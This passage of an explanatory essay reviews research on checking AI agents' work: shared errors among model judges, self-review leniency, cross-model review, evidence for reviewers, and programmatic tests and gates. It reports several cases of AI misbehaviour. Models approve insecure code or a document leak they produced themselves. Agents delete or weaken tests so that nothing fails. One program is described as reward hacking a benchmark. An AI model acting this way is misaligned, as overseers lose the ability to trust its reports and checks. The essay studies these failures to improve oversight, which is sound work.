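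They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

### How much nine judges are worth

If judges share errors, a panel of nine provides less information than nine independent opinions. Kohli (2026) measured this loss in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers as judges. In the main task, each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

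The number of effective votes comes from a formula in survey statistics. If n votes each have variance v, and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes when the average correlation between them (r) is 0, and as one vote when r is 1. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440, which gives 1.99 votes. With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391).

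The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items in the main task, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

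Ambiguous items, on which a judge that disagrees with most people may still have a reasonable interpretation, explain only a small part of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation fell to 0.06, so the models must have other difficulties in common. The correlation was at least as high when judges chose between two answers, a task with clear labels.

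A judge designed differently might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five used rubrics to judge material such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human verdicts.

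They then picked out the errors each decision model was most confident about, twelve from each of seven sets of material. The language models repeated 96.0% of these errors for one decision model, Jev, and 86.5% for the other, Perplexity's Decider. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about 50% and 48%. These baselines already account for a tendency to give a particular wrong score, because they are based on how often each judge gave that score to other items with the same rubric criterion and human label.

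These results undermine a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts are kept and the rest go to a better judge. The cheap judge's most confident errors never reach the better judge, which would usually have repeated them anyway. When the better judge was itself one of the cheaper language models, this arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. It did often cut costs by more than half.

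However, some of the confident errors may not have been errors. Where several people had scored an item, they disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The human raters may also have followed conventions that were not in the rubrics given to the models.

### From short questions to long reviews

Reviewing agents' work differs from taking a multiple-choice test, so these numbers don't show that a code reviewer misses 60% of a worker's mistakes, or that nine reviewers are worth two. In a multiple-choice test, every model reads the same short text and chooses one of a few answers. A reviewer decides which files to open, can run the code and may report any number of problems. It can miss a defect because it never opened the right file, and two reviewers may open different files. Kohli also warns that the correlation may differ for code review.

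Long reviews can fail in ways that short questions don't test. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) examined reviews where a change goes through several rounds of comments and corrections. Models missed defects mainly because they lost track of them between rounds. Two reviewers might lose track of the same defect or of different ones, and data on single questions can't show which is more likely.

A reviewer may also have less information to work with than a model answering a question. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a separate specification can compare the code only with itself, not with what somebody wanted. If the billing worker misunderstands what a refund is and writes clear, consistent code for the wrong thing, the reviewer may find nothing wrong. The paper also claims that two models with the same blind spots together miss about as many defects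 as one alone, but this is true only in the extreme case where both miss exactly the same defects. In the earlier example, a second reviewer reduced the misses from 40% to 25%.

The experiments on programs are a better guide than the multiple-choice tests because they measured failures in working code. But they used short programs with exact specifications, and they measured whether agents make the same mistakes when writing code rather than whether they miss them in review. OpenAI's reviewer did worse on Codex's code than on human code, which fits the idea of shared blind spots but doesn't prove it.

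Shared errors have turned up in student programs, agents' programs, multiple-choice answers, text inference and rubric scores, so they probably occur in reviews of long agent work too. The size of the effect there is uncertain. A team could measure it by giving several reviewers the same changes with known defects and recording which defects each one misses.

### Can a wide sweep make up for shared blind spots?

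In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, software engineer Danjou defends using many imperfect reviewers. He has a group of agents look for faults in each of his pull requests from different angles, such as security, databases and missing error handling. He accepts that they share a model and therefore blind spots. But he argues that the worker has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to raise one problem worth a second look. Running many cheap reviews from different angles makes it more likely that at least one agent will notice a real problem, even if none of them is reliable.

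The argument is sound but limited. The disappointing results above mostly concern majority votes, which a sweep doesn't use. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses a defect with probability 0.1 or 0.7, depending on the defect. If a team acts only on problems that at least three of five reviewers report, it misses 42% of all defects, slightly more than with one reviewer, because the majority usually overlooks the hard ones. If it looks at every problem that any reviewer reports, it misses 8.4%.

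The number of effective votes can therefore understate how many defects a sweep catches. The reviewers in this example have a correlation of 0.375, so nine of them count as 2.25 effective votes. Yet only 2% of the defects get past all nine, while 16% would get past two independent reviewers.

But a sweep can't find a defect that no reviewer can detect. Suppose instead that every reviewer always misses the same fifth of the defects, and misses each of the others with probability 0.25. The average miss rate is again 40%, and the correlation is again 0.375.

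| Number of reviewers | Defects all miss if independent | Half missed at 10%, half at 70% | A fifth invisible, the rest missed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The last two columns are identical for one or two reviewers, so a team that tested only pairs couldn't tell which situation it was in. With nine reviewers, the situation with invisible defects leaves ten times as many defects as the other. In that situation, reviewers after the fifth catch almost nothing more.

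Kohli's data suggest that a sweep would help but would leave a lot of sorting to do afterwards. An average judge was wrong on 32% of the 1,000 items in the main task, but all nine were wrong on only 5%, so at least one judge was right on nearly every item. All nine were right on only 29%. The judges disagreed on the remaining 66%, so a person would have had to settle about two thirds of the items to benefit from the dissenting judges.

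Giving reviewers different angles may help more than the table suggests. Suppose half the defects concern security and half concern speed. A security reviewer misses 10% of the security defects and 70% of the others, and a speed reviewer does the reverse. Each still misses 40% on average, but together they miss only 7%, compared with 16% for independent reviewers. The covariance is negative here because each reviewer is strong where the other is weak. Danjou's instructions are meant to get this effect from one model. Whether they do depends on how much telling the model to look for security problems helps it recognise them.

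Every extra reviewer also adds false alarms, as Danjou admits. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. In the earlier example of 200 changes, 20 of them defective, one reviewer caught 12 defective changes and wrongly flagged 18 clean ones. Five such reviewers, with defects of the 0.1 and 0.7 kind, would catch about 18. If their false alarms were independent, they would also flag about 74 clean changes, and precision would fall from 40% to 20%.

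The four extra reviewers find about six more defective changes and add about 56 false alarms. If checking a finding takes ten minutes and a false alarm takes up another ten, as assumed earlier, the extra reviewers save time only if each extra defect would otherwise have taken up more than about three hours. If the reviewers tend to raise the same false alarms, the team spends less time on them, because it can merge the duplicates.

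A team could give the sorting to another agent, but that agent may have the same blind spots. In the worst case, it would recognise a reported defect only as often as it would have found it alone, so it would keep 90% of the easy defects that the sweep found and only 30% of the hard ones. The final catch rate would be about 57%, slightly below the 60% of a single reviewer. Confirming a specific claim is usually easier than finding the problem, so the real loss should be smaller, but most of the lost defects would be the hard ones that the sweep was meant to catch. Danjou instead relies on automated checks that he wrote and read himself, and on a final look at each change, mainly for conflicts with his company's unwritten knowledge. He also says he can't cleanly prove that the agents catch more than he would alone.

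## Does a fresh reviewer or a different model catch more?

A reviewer can differ from the worker in four ways. It may not have seen the conversation in which the worker did the job, it may be a different model, and it may have a different role or different information. These differences usually occur together. The reviewer in the billing example started in a new session, had instructions to look for faults and followed the refund into the ledger, so nobody could tell which of these led it to catch the decimal refund.

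Knowing whether a fresh reviewer or a different model catches more would help a company choose between them. Starting a new session is easy, while using a second model may mean giving another supplier access to the company's code.

### Ten kinds of review on the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten kinds of review on 30 pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model then put five errors into each piece, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing feature. Each kind of review ran three times on each piece, for a total of 900 sessions, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors.

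The results include F1, a score that balances catch rate and precision and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

A reviewer with a precision of 30% and a catch rate of 20% has an F1 of 24%. Song calculated F1 for each session and averaged the scores, so the rows below don't follow the formula exactly.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
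| Same model, same conversation (self-review) | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second pass in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Same model as a subagent, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same model, fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with the original request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
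| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the original request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

Most of these differences could be chance. Song compared the fresh session with each of the other nine kinds of review, and only the second pass differed significantly, by doing worse. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead of under four points over the fresh session is well within the noise for 30 pieces of work. The fresh session beat self-review by only 1.5 points, and the subagent scored below self-review even though it also started in a new session.

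The second-pass prompt told the model that it might have missed something and should check again, especially the parts it hadn't mentioned. If the model followed that instruction, its second list was bound to look worse on its own, because the first list already had the errors that were easiest for it to find. Counting both lists together is fairer. In the first run, they matched 53 of the 150 errors, while two fresh sessions matched 64. In an earlier preprint, Song found that a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without catching more. Asking an agent to "check again" in the same conversation therefore doesn't seem worth the effort.

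### One review from each model

The better argument for a second model is that combining its review with one from the first model catches more errors. In the first run, a fresh session with the same model and a review by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh sessions with the same model matched 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction). All of these reviewers saw only the work.

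The first fresh session had matched 56 errors. A second one added only 8, whereas GPT-5.4 added 29. GPT-5.4 may have added more because it is better at finding errors, rather than because it is a different model. It matched 64 errors by itself, as many as the two same-model sessions together. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces with complete records. The mixed pair matched 57% of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

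So the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one. That would require a second set of work, written by GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 is just the stronger reviewer, it should catch more than Claude in both sets. If using a different model matters more, each should do better on the other's work.

A weak outside model didn't improve on self-review's F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three models, raised few false alarms but also caught few errors. Adding more models soon brought little benefit too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer, the share of errors matched rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

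Compared with same-model reviewers, the outside models did worse on code than on prose. On the code modules, the fresh session scored 40.7% and the best outside condition 37.2%. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions (30% to 42%) beat all four same-model ones (17% to 25%). These results come from ten pieces of each kind, and Song gives no margins of error, so I wouldn't base a policy on them. Nearly one in ten of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of those flagged a real feature or tool specific to Claude as nonexistent.

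### How far to trust the experiment

Song worked alone, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The bigger problem is that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, only results that another Claude session copied into files. Song discarded one run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining runs may be sound, but nobody can verify them.

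The matching program may have favoured the outside models because it compared key words in the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. GPT-5.4 also ran inside an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentions an answer file, but that doesn't rule out that it had access to one.

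The 56.7% is also the best result among the available mixed pairs, but even the worst, at 44.7%, beat the best same-model pair. When Song made the same comparison on published results from another benchmark, the mixed pair gained 0.5 points over two same-model reviews, which is within the margin of error. This doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't refute it either, because that benchmark used models from early 2024 and a simpler task, marking whole answers as right or wrong.

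### Models go easy on what they have just done

The small gap between self-review and a fresh session is surprising given two studies from 2024. Huang and colleagues found that models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to a preference for that writing. But a model may prefer its own answer because it is better.

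Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this problem by having models rate the same action in different settings. In one setting, the model wrote a code patch and then rated it, either in the same response or when the user asked in the next message. In the other, the user supplied the patch in a new conversation. They tested ten models on code and on simulated computer tasks.

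In a new conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next message and to 89% when it did so in the same response. The models mainly overrated their faulty patches. In another test, models had followed planted instructions to write insecure code. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve that code when it was part of their own conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it itself.

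Giving the models more room to reason didn't help consistently. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed the rating by less than half a point out of ten. The rating changed more when the model saw the action in its own earlier turn. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) claims in its title that labels do cause bias. Teams can leave out the author's name without losing anything.

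This leniency is easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, its ratings stayed at 99% even when the format presented the patches as its own. A team that tests its reviewer on ready-made examples could therefore find no problem, then get worse results when the agent reviews its own work.

Song's experiment did not test how a model judges a mistake it has just made in the same conversation. The errors were added to the work in separate sessions, and the self-reviewing model then received the altered version from the user. Real self-review could therefore still be strongly biased, even though self-review and a fresh session nearly tied in the experiment. However, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they don't know how large the effect is in an agent session that lasts for hours.

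### A new session is still the same model

Starting a new session removes the conversation, but the reviewer may still favour work that resembles its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for this where taste should play no part. They used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test. For each judge, they took criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly passed it:

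ratio = wrong passes for its own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

Both quantities are rates. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unrelated models' failures and 15% of its own, the ratio is 1.5.

On the code tests, 8 of 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, but 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these tests were correct, so its high ratio may represent few actual mistakes. On the tests of simple instructions, only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On medical answers with more subjective criteria, several judges were harder on themselves than on others, while GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of judges did. Using a panel reduced the bias on the simple instructions but did not remove it.

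A different model from the same family may not be different enough. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked anonymised answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. They favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. Removing the rubric made no difference for seven of the eight, so rewriting the criteria is unlikely to remove the bias.

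Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give the broadest evidence that a different model helps. They studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, with one model solving and another deciding whether to accept the answer. They measured what the checker adds:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

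On average, the gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. The gain is the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy, so if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

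Some of that advantage may come from the pairings, because strong models often checked weaker solvers from other families, whose answers left more room for improvement. But that doesn't explain why stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family. The newest models in the study gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, and Lu and colleagues suspect these models had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from one recent family, Qwen3, and in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families.

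Lu and colleagues used short problems with definite answers, and their models were mostly small by current standards. But they varied solvers and checkers across several model families, which Song did not, so their results make it more plausible that some of Song's gain came from using a different model.

### What the reviewer needs to see

No choice of model helps if the reviewer lacks the information that would expose the mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

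Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran this comparison on seven public datasets, changing only what the judge could see. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges scored 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

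They also varied the amount and kind of material on a set of answers in which people had marked the errors.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First test** | | |
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| A source for a different question | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |
| **Second test, with a list of requirements** | | |
| The right source | 93% | 3.4 |
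| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 91% | 3.7 |
| Numbered source, with a citation for every complaint | 92% | 2.9 |

The three nearest sentences made up about 11% of the source, so a reviewer may need very little material if it is the right material. The wrong source made the judge flag more of everything, including some real errors by chance. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the catch rate by only 2 to 5 points.

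In this table, a small language model decided whether a complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter method based on quoted text, the source no longer improved the catch rate. The result on the 1,100 claims doesn't depend on any matching, so it is safer to rely on. Kumar and colleagues also wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set.

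Giving a judge a correct reference answer can lower its score. On news summaries, the judge scored 77% with the original article. When it also received a good summary written by a person, its score fell to 62% because it started flagging true sentences that the person had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer. This suggests caution about giving a code reviewer a single reference solution when many designs would be acceptable.

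The harm grows when an agent acts on the findings. Kumar and colleagues had models write answers that had to meet certain requirements, sent them a judge's complaints and let them revise once. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After revision, that fell to 70% if the judge had never seen the requirements, but rose to 88% if it had, and to 87% if the models were simply told to revise. The uninformed judge's complaints led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and violate 331 they had met. In a smaller test with three rounds of such complaints, each round made the answers worse.

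An automatic loop between worker and reviewer could do the same damage if the reviewer lacks the rules file. But a reviewer with the right information can still give bad feedback. On arithmetic problems, the main judge made the answers slightly worse even when it could read the problem, while a judge from another model family improved them.

### Show the evidence, hide the argument

The location of the errors partly explains why these results may seem to conflict with the advice to start a reviewer afresh, and with Song's figures, in which both Gemini models did slightly better without the original request. Many of Song's planted errors, such as contradictions, were visible in the work itself. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them was. Giving the reviewer the source raised the catch rate by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside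 the answer, but lowered it by 10 when the evidence was entirely in the answer, though some of that drop came from two sets of translations.

The two pieces of advice also concern different material. The request, the rules file, the ledger code and the test results are evidence about whether the refund is correct. A note from the worker saying that a decimal amount is fine because the ledger converts it later is an argument. A reviewer that reads the note first may accept it without opening the ledger code and seeing that it doesn't convert the amount. The reviewer should therefore get the evidence and do its own review before it sees the worker's explanation.

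Sometimes the conversation is itself the evidence. PolicyGuard's verifier, for example, needed what the customer had said, but not the agent's reasons for thinking the booking was allowed. I infer this distinction between evidence and reasoning from two separate results. None of these studies tested it directly by giving one reviewer all the evidence and another the same evidence plus the worker's reasoning.

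### A reviewer whose job is to disagree

The evidence is weakest for changing the role. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* is a developer's account of a system used on more than 500 pull requests. The system has 22 pairs of agents, most of them assigned to a particular service. One agent in each pair looks for faults and the other defends the code. The defender must mark each finding as valid, invalid or impossible to settle from the code, and needs specific counter-evidence to reject one.

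The defenders succeeded mostly by finding information the reviewers had missed. One reviewer reported an unused component, and the defender found that two files outside the change used it. Another reviewer reported a possible security hole in a database query. The defender read seven related files and found that the service was designed to handle access differently.

The developer reports a false-positive rate of about 7%, compared with 30% to 60% for a single reviewer on the same code. But a false positive here means a finding that the defender rejected, so a defender that accepted every finding would produce a rate of zero. The system may well be useful, but this rate isn't evidence of that. People check about a tenth of the rejected findings each week, which can reveal valid findings that were rejected but not invalid ones that were accepted.

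### Choosing a second reviewer

The first change to make is to stop agents from approving their own work in the conversation where they did it. This costs little, and the evidence for it is fairly strong, because Khullar and colleagues held the action constant and found the bias in every model they tested, though not on every task. Because of this bias, a team with money for two reviews should start two sessions instead of asking one session to look again.

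The evidence that it helps to give the reviewer the rules, sources and surrounding code is at least as strong, and I would do this before paying for a better model. Most of that evidence comes from short texts, but the same reasoning applies to code. A reviewer that has never seen the rule about whole cents can't know that $13.33 breaks it.

If the team then wants another reviewer, it should choose a model from a different family that is about as capable as the worker. The evidence for this is moderate. Lu and colleagues found the advantage on short problems. Song found it on longer work, but the records were unreliable and GPT-5.4 may simply have been better. A cheap outside model isn't worth adding just because it is different. If the outside model is clearly the stronger reviewer, two reviews by that model may work about as well as one from each.

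None of these choices comes close to catching everything. Song's best pair still missed 65 of the 150 planted errors.

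## Which checks should be run by a program instead of judged by an agent?

A reviewer that reads the refund function and concludes that it returns whole cents is giving an opinion. A test that calls the function for a customer with 20 of 30 days left and gets 13.3267 shows that it doesn't. A type checker can reject code that passes a decimal to a ledger that expects a whole number, and a query can show what the ledger contains after a refund. A formal proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones somebody chose to test, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step is valid.

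A model may overlook the decimal because the code looks tidy or the worker explained it well, but neither changes what the function returns. A deterministic check can therefore catch a mistake that every available reviewer would miss.

Someone still has to decide what to run and what result to expect. A test that expects 13.33 and compares amounts only to the nearest cent passes the faulty function. Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, points out that Lean can check a proof but not whether the theorem is the one its author meant to state. He also warns of tests that assert only that true is true, and of agents that delete the tests so that nothing fails.

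### Tests written by the agent under test

Workers often write the tests for their own code, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this hides a fault. They had five models solve short Python problems, kept solutions that gave some wrong answers, and chose the fault that was hardest to detect for each problem. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

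The tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, and those written after the code detected about 14%. Asking a model that had seen the code to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, didn't close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to check its tests, it wrote nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

Tests written from the description detected more faults than the others, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less. Many of the other tests therefore probably triggered a fault but missed it because they expected the wrong answer. Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard ones and used mostly small, cheap models.

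An agent that runs its tests and repairs its code until they pass can end up in the same position. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most failures were cases where the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's hidden ones. A wrong test can also lead the agent to break correct code. Other tests run but check little. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that missing assertions alone accounted for more than 44% of the faults in tests written by coding agents. Such a test might issue a refund without checking the amount that reached the ledger.

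*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that a separate verifier write tests from the specification before it sees the code. Nobody may change these tests afterwards, though the verifier can add more once it has read the code. If a test fails, the agent that wrote the code receives an example of the failure but never the test itself, because an agent that can see the tests may build only what they check. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can call its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what it was asked to build.

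In an experiment, Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier in a fresh context detected more of them than the worker's own tests did (p = 0.006). Using a verifier from another provider brought no further improvement, so fresh context seems to have mattered more here than a different model. The verifiers occasionally wrote a test that required the wrong behaviour. The workers' programs were correct before the faults were planted, so the experiment shows that the workers' tests were incomplete but doesn't measure how often a worker misreads the specification.

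A program can also check whether the tests would catch a mistake. In mutation analysis, a tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "round to the nearest cent" with "round down", and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they don't check that behaviour. This would show the billing team that its tests don't cover rounding, but not whether the customer should get 1332 cents or 1333.

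### A verdict that no model can award

Many agent tasks come without tests, so someone has to work out what to check each time. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses models in six separate roles to work out the checks and an ordinary program to produce the verdict.

| Role | Job | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Turns the worker's run into separate claims | Finishes before any check runs, so it can't fit the claims to the results |
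| Compiler | Lists what must be true for the work to be acceptable | For the final result, sees the task and the starting conditions but not the worker's files or account |
| Critic | Looks for missing and excessive requirements | Can't run anything |
| Oracle | Proposes a way to check each requirement | Can't run the check |
| Executor | Runs the check and saves the evidence | Can't decide whether the evidence is good enough |
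| Judger | Audits whether the check was adequate and ran properly | Can order another run but can't set the verdict |

Suppose the billing worker reports that refunds work because all its tests pass. The extractor turns the run into claims, for example that a refund for 20 of 30 days comes to 1333 cents and that the ledger stores this amount, and records which claims depend on which others. The compiler reads the original request and writes the requirement that cancelling with 20 days left must add a refund of 1333 cents to the ledger. The compiler isn't shown the worker's report, so the worker can't weaken the requirement to "the tests pass".

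The critic then tries to think of a wrong program that meets every requirement. It might point out that a program could meet this requirement and also refund customers who never cancelled, so the compiler adds another. The critic also looks for a correct program that the requirements would reject. When it has no more objections, the oracle proposes cancelling a test subscription and reading the ledger. The executor does so and saves the output, and the judger audits it.

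A program computes the verdict by fixed rules. The work is "verified" only if every check holds on conclusive evidence, and "refuted" if a required condition conclusively fails. If a check crashes or the judger rejects it, the work is "unverified" unless another check has refuted it. If one check can't run in the available environment but all the others hold, the verdict is "partial". Weaker evidence gets the label "supported". The worker's own record of a successful test can't settle a question about the finished ledger.

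Although no model can award a pass under these rules, models still decide what a pass requires. If the compiler and critic both overlook a requirement, work that violates it can still pass. The roles were also less separate in Sun and colleagues' experiments than in the design, because the software they used relied on instructions alone to enforce some limits on the roles' tools.

The test covered 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, with five recorded attempts at each. The verifier had to pick a successful attempt, but its choice could affect the result in only 36 tasks, because in the others all five attempts had succeeded or all had failed. It chose correctly in 30 of the 36. A judge built on the same model, which compared the attempts and scored them, chose correctly in 24. Over all 89 tasks, the verifier picked a successful attempt in 80 and the judge in 74. The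 judge's strongest published version, which uses a different model, reached about 78, so the verifier's lead over the best available judge is about two tasks.

Even that lead may be overstated, because when several attempts tied for first place, the verifier got credit as long as one of them had succeeded. A five-level verdict produces ties more easily than a fine-grained score, and a verifier that ranked every attempt equal would have got credit for all 36.

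The more useful result comes from running the verifier while an agent worked, so that the agent could correct what the checks refuted.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Agent with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public mathematics problems) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (finding inputs that crash vulnerable software) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

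On Terminal-Bench, the agent with the verifier solved 16 tasks that the agent alone failed, but failed 6 that the agent alone solved. Each version attempted each task once, and the version with the verifier took about ten times as long. The agent alone didn't get that extra time, so some of the gain may come from using more computing. Checking a recorded attempt took tens of minutes, whereas producing one took about three minutes and cost two cents.

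The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. One task was to write a fast program that finds a particular property of a matrix (a grid of numbers), and every answer had to satisfy a given equation. The benchmark tested correctness on only one matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. The executor tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the equation failed. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, meaning that it exploited the benchmark's tests instead of doing the task. The term seems too strong for a rounding error on a matrix with entries around 10²³, though the worker had seen a similar failure in its own testing and delivered the program anyway. Either way, anyone can rerun the saved example, which isn't possible with a judge's low score.

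The verifier still relies on models' judgement in places, as its six wrong choices show. In two tasks, it compared the work with something the worker had produced, such as a database the worker had repaired. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the remaining two, the decisive check couldn't run. Sun and colleagues tried a stronger model, which corrected some errors of this kind but still accepted the repaired database as proof that the database was correct.

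### What a gate lets through

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, call a deterministic check a gate and point out that a gate passes any output that contains an error its rule doesn't cover. A gate that requires refunds to be whole numbers accepts 1333, but it also accepts 1332, 0 and 199900.

Their design is meant to limit this by checking the work at three levels of specification. The agent turns a request into a plan, then into single steps. One verifier checks the result of each step, another checks whether the results fit together as the plan assumed, and a third compares the final answer with the request. For the refund, these might check that the function returns a whole number, that the ledger reads it in the same unit, and that the customer gets the right amount.

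At each level the gates run first, and a model then judges only the work that passes them. An ordinary program enforces every rejection and sends the work back to the level where the fault arose, so a bad step doesn't force the agent to make a new plan. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent stops and reports which level failed.

Afoud and Wu have tested only part of this, on a very small scale. They compared five versions of an agent in 47 runs, using an 8-billion-parameter model and five questions that each required four linked facts. The two versions without verification always ran until they hit a limit and never gave an answer. A version with gates and no planner answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Those ten runs were two passes through the same five questions with identical results, so the version answered four of the five questions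 correctly.

The pilot can't show that the gates caused the improvement, because the version with gates also stopped the agent from repeating an action, and that change alone might have let it finish. Gates led to eight corrected outputs and the judge to only one, but the judge was the same small model as the worker. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot didn't test whether gates catch confident mistakes.

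Afoud and Wu haven't built the verifier that checks how results fit together. In one failed run, a step returned a person's name, and the next step used it as the name of a region whose coast somebody had explored. The answers passed every gate because each was of the type its own step required and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. A gate that compared each step's output with the input the next step required would have caught the error. When Afoud and Wu gave the agent a planner without this verifier, the number of correct answers fell from eight in ten runs to one in ten.

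In another run, the agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer. All seven gates passed it, but the judge flagged it, and a new gate for this error took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu therefore suggest running a judge during development and turning the errors it repeatedly catches into gates, much as OpenAI's team turns its documentation into linters. The judge then only has to look for errors that no program can recognise.

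### Can a model tell which rules a program can check?

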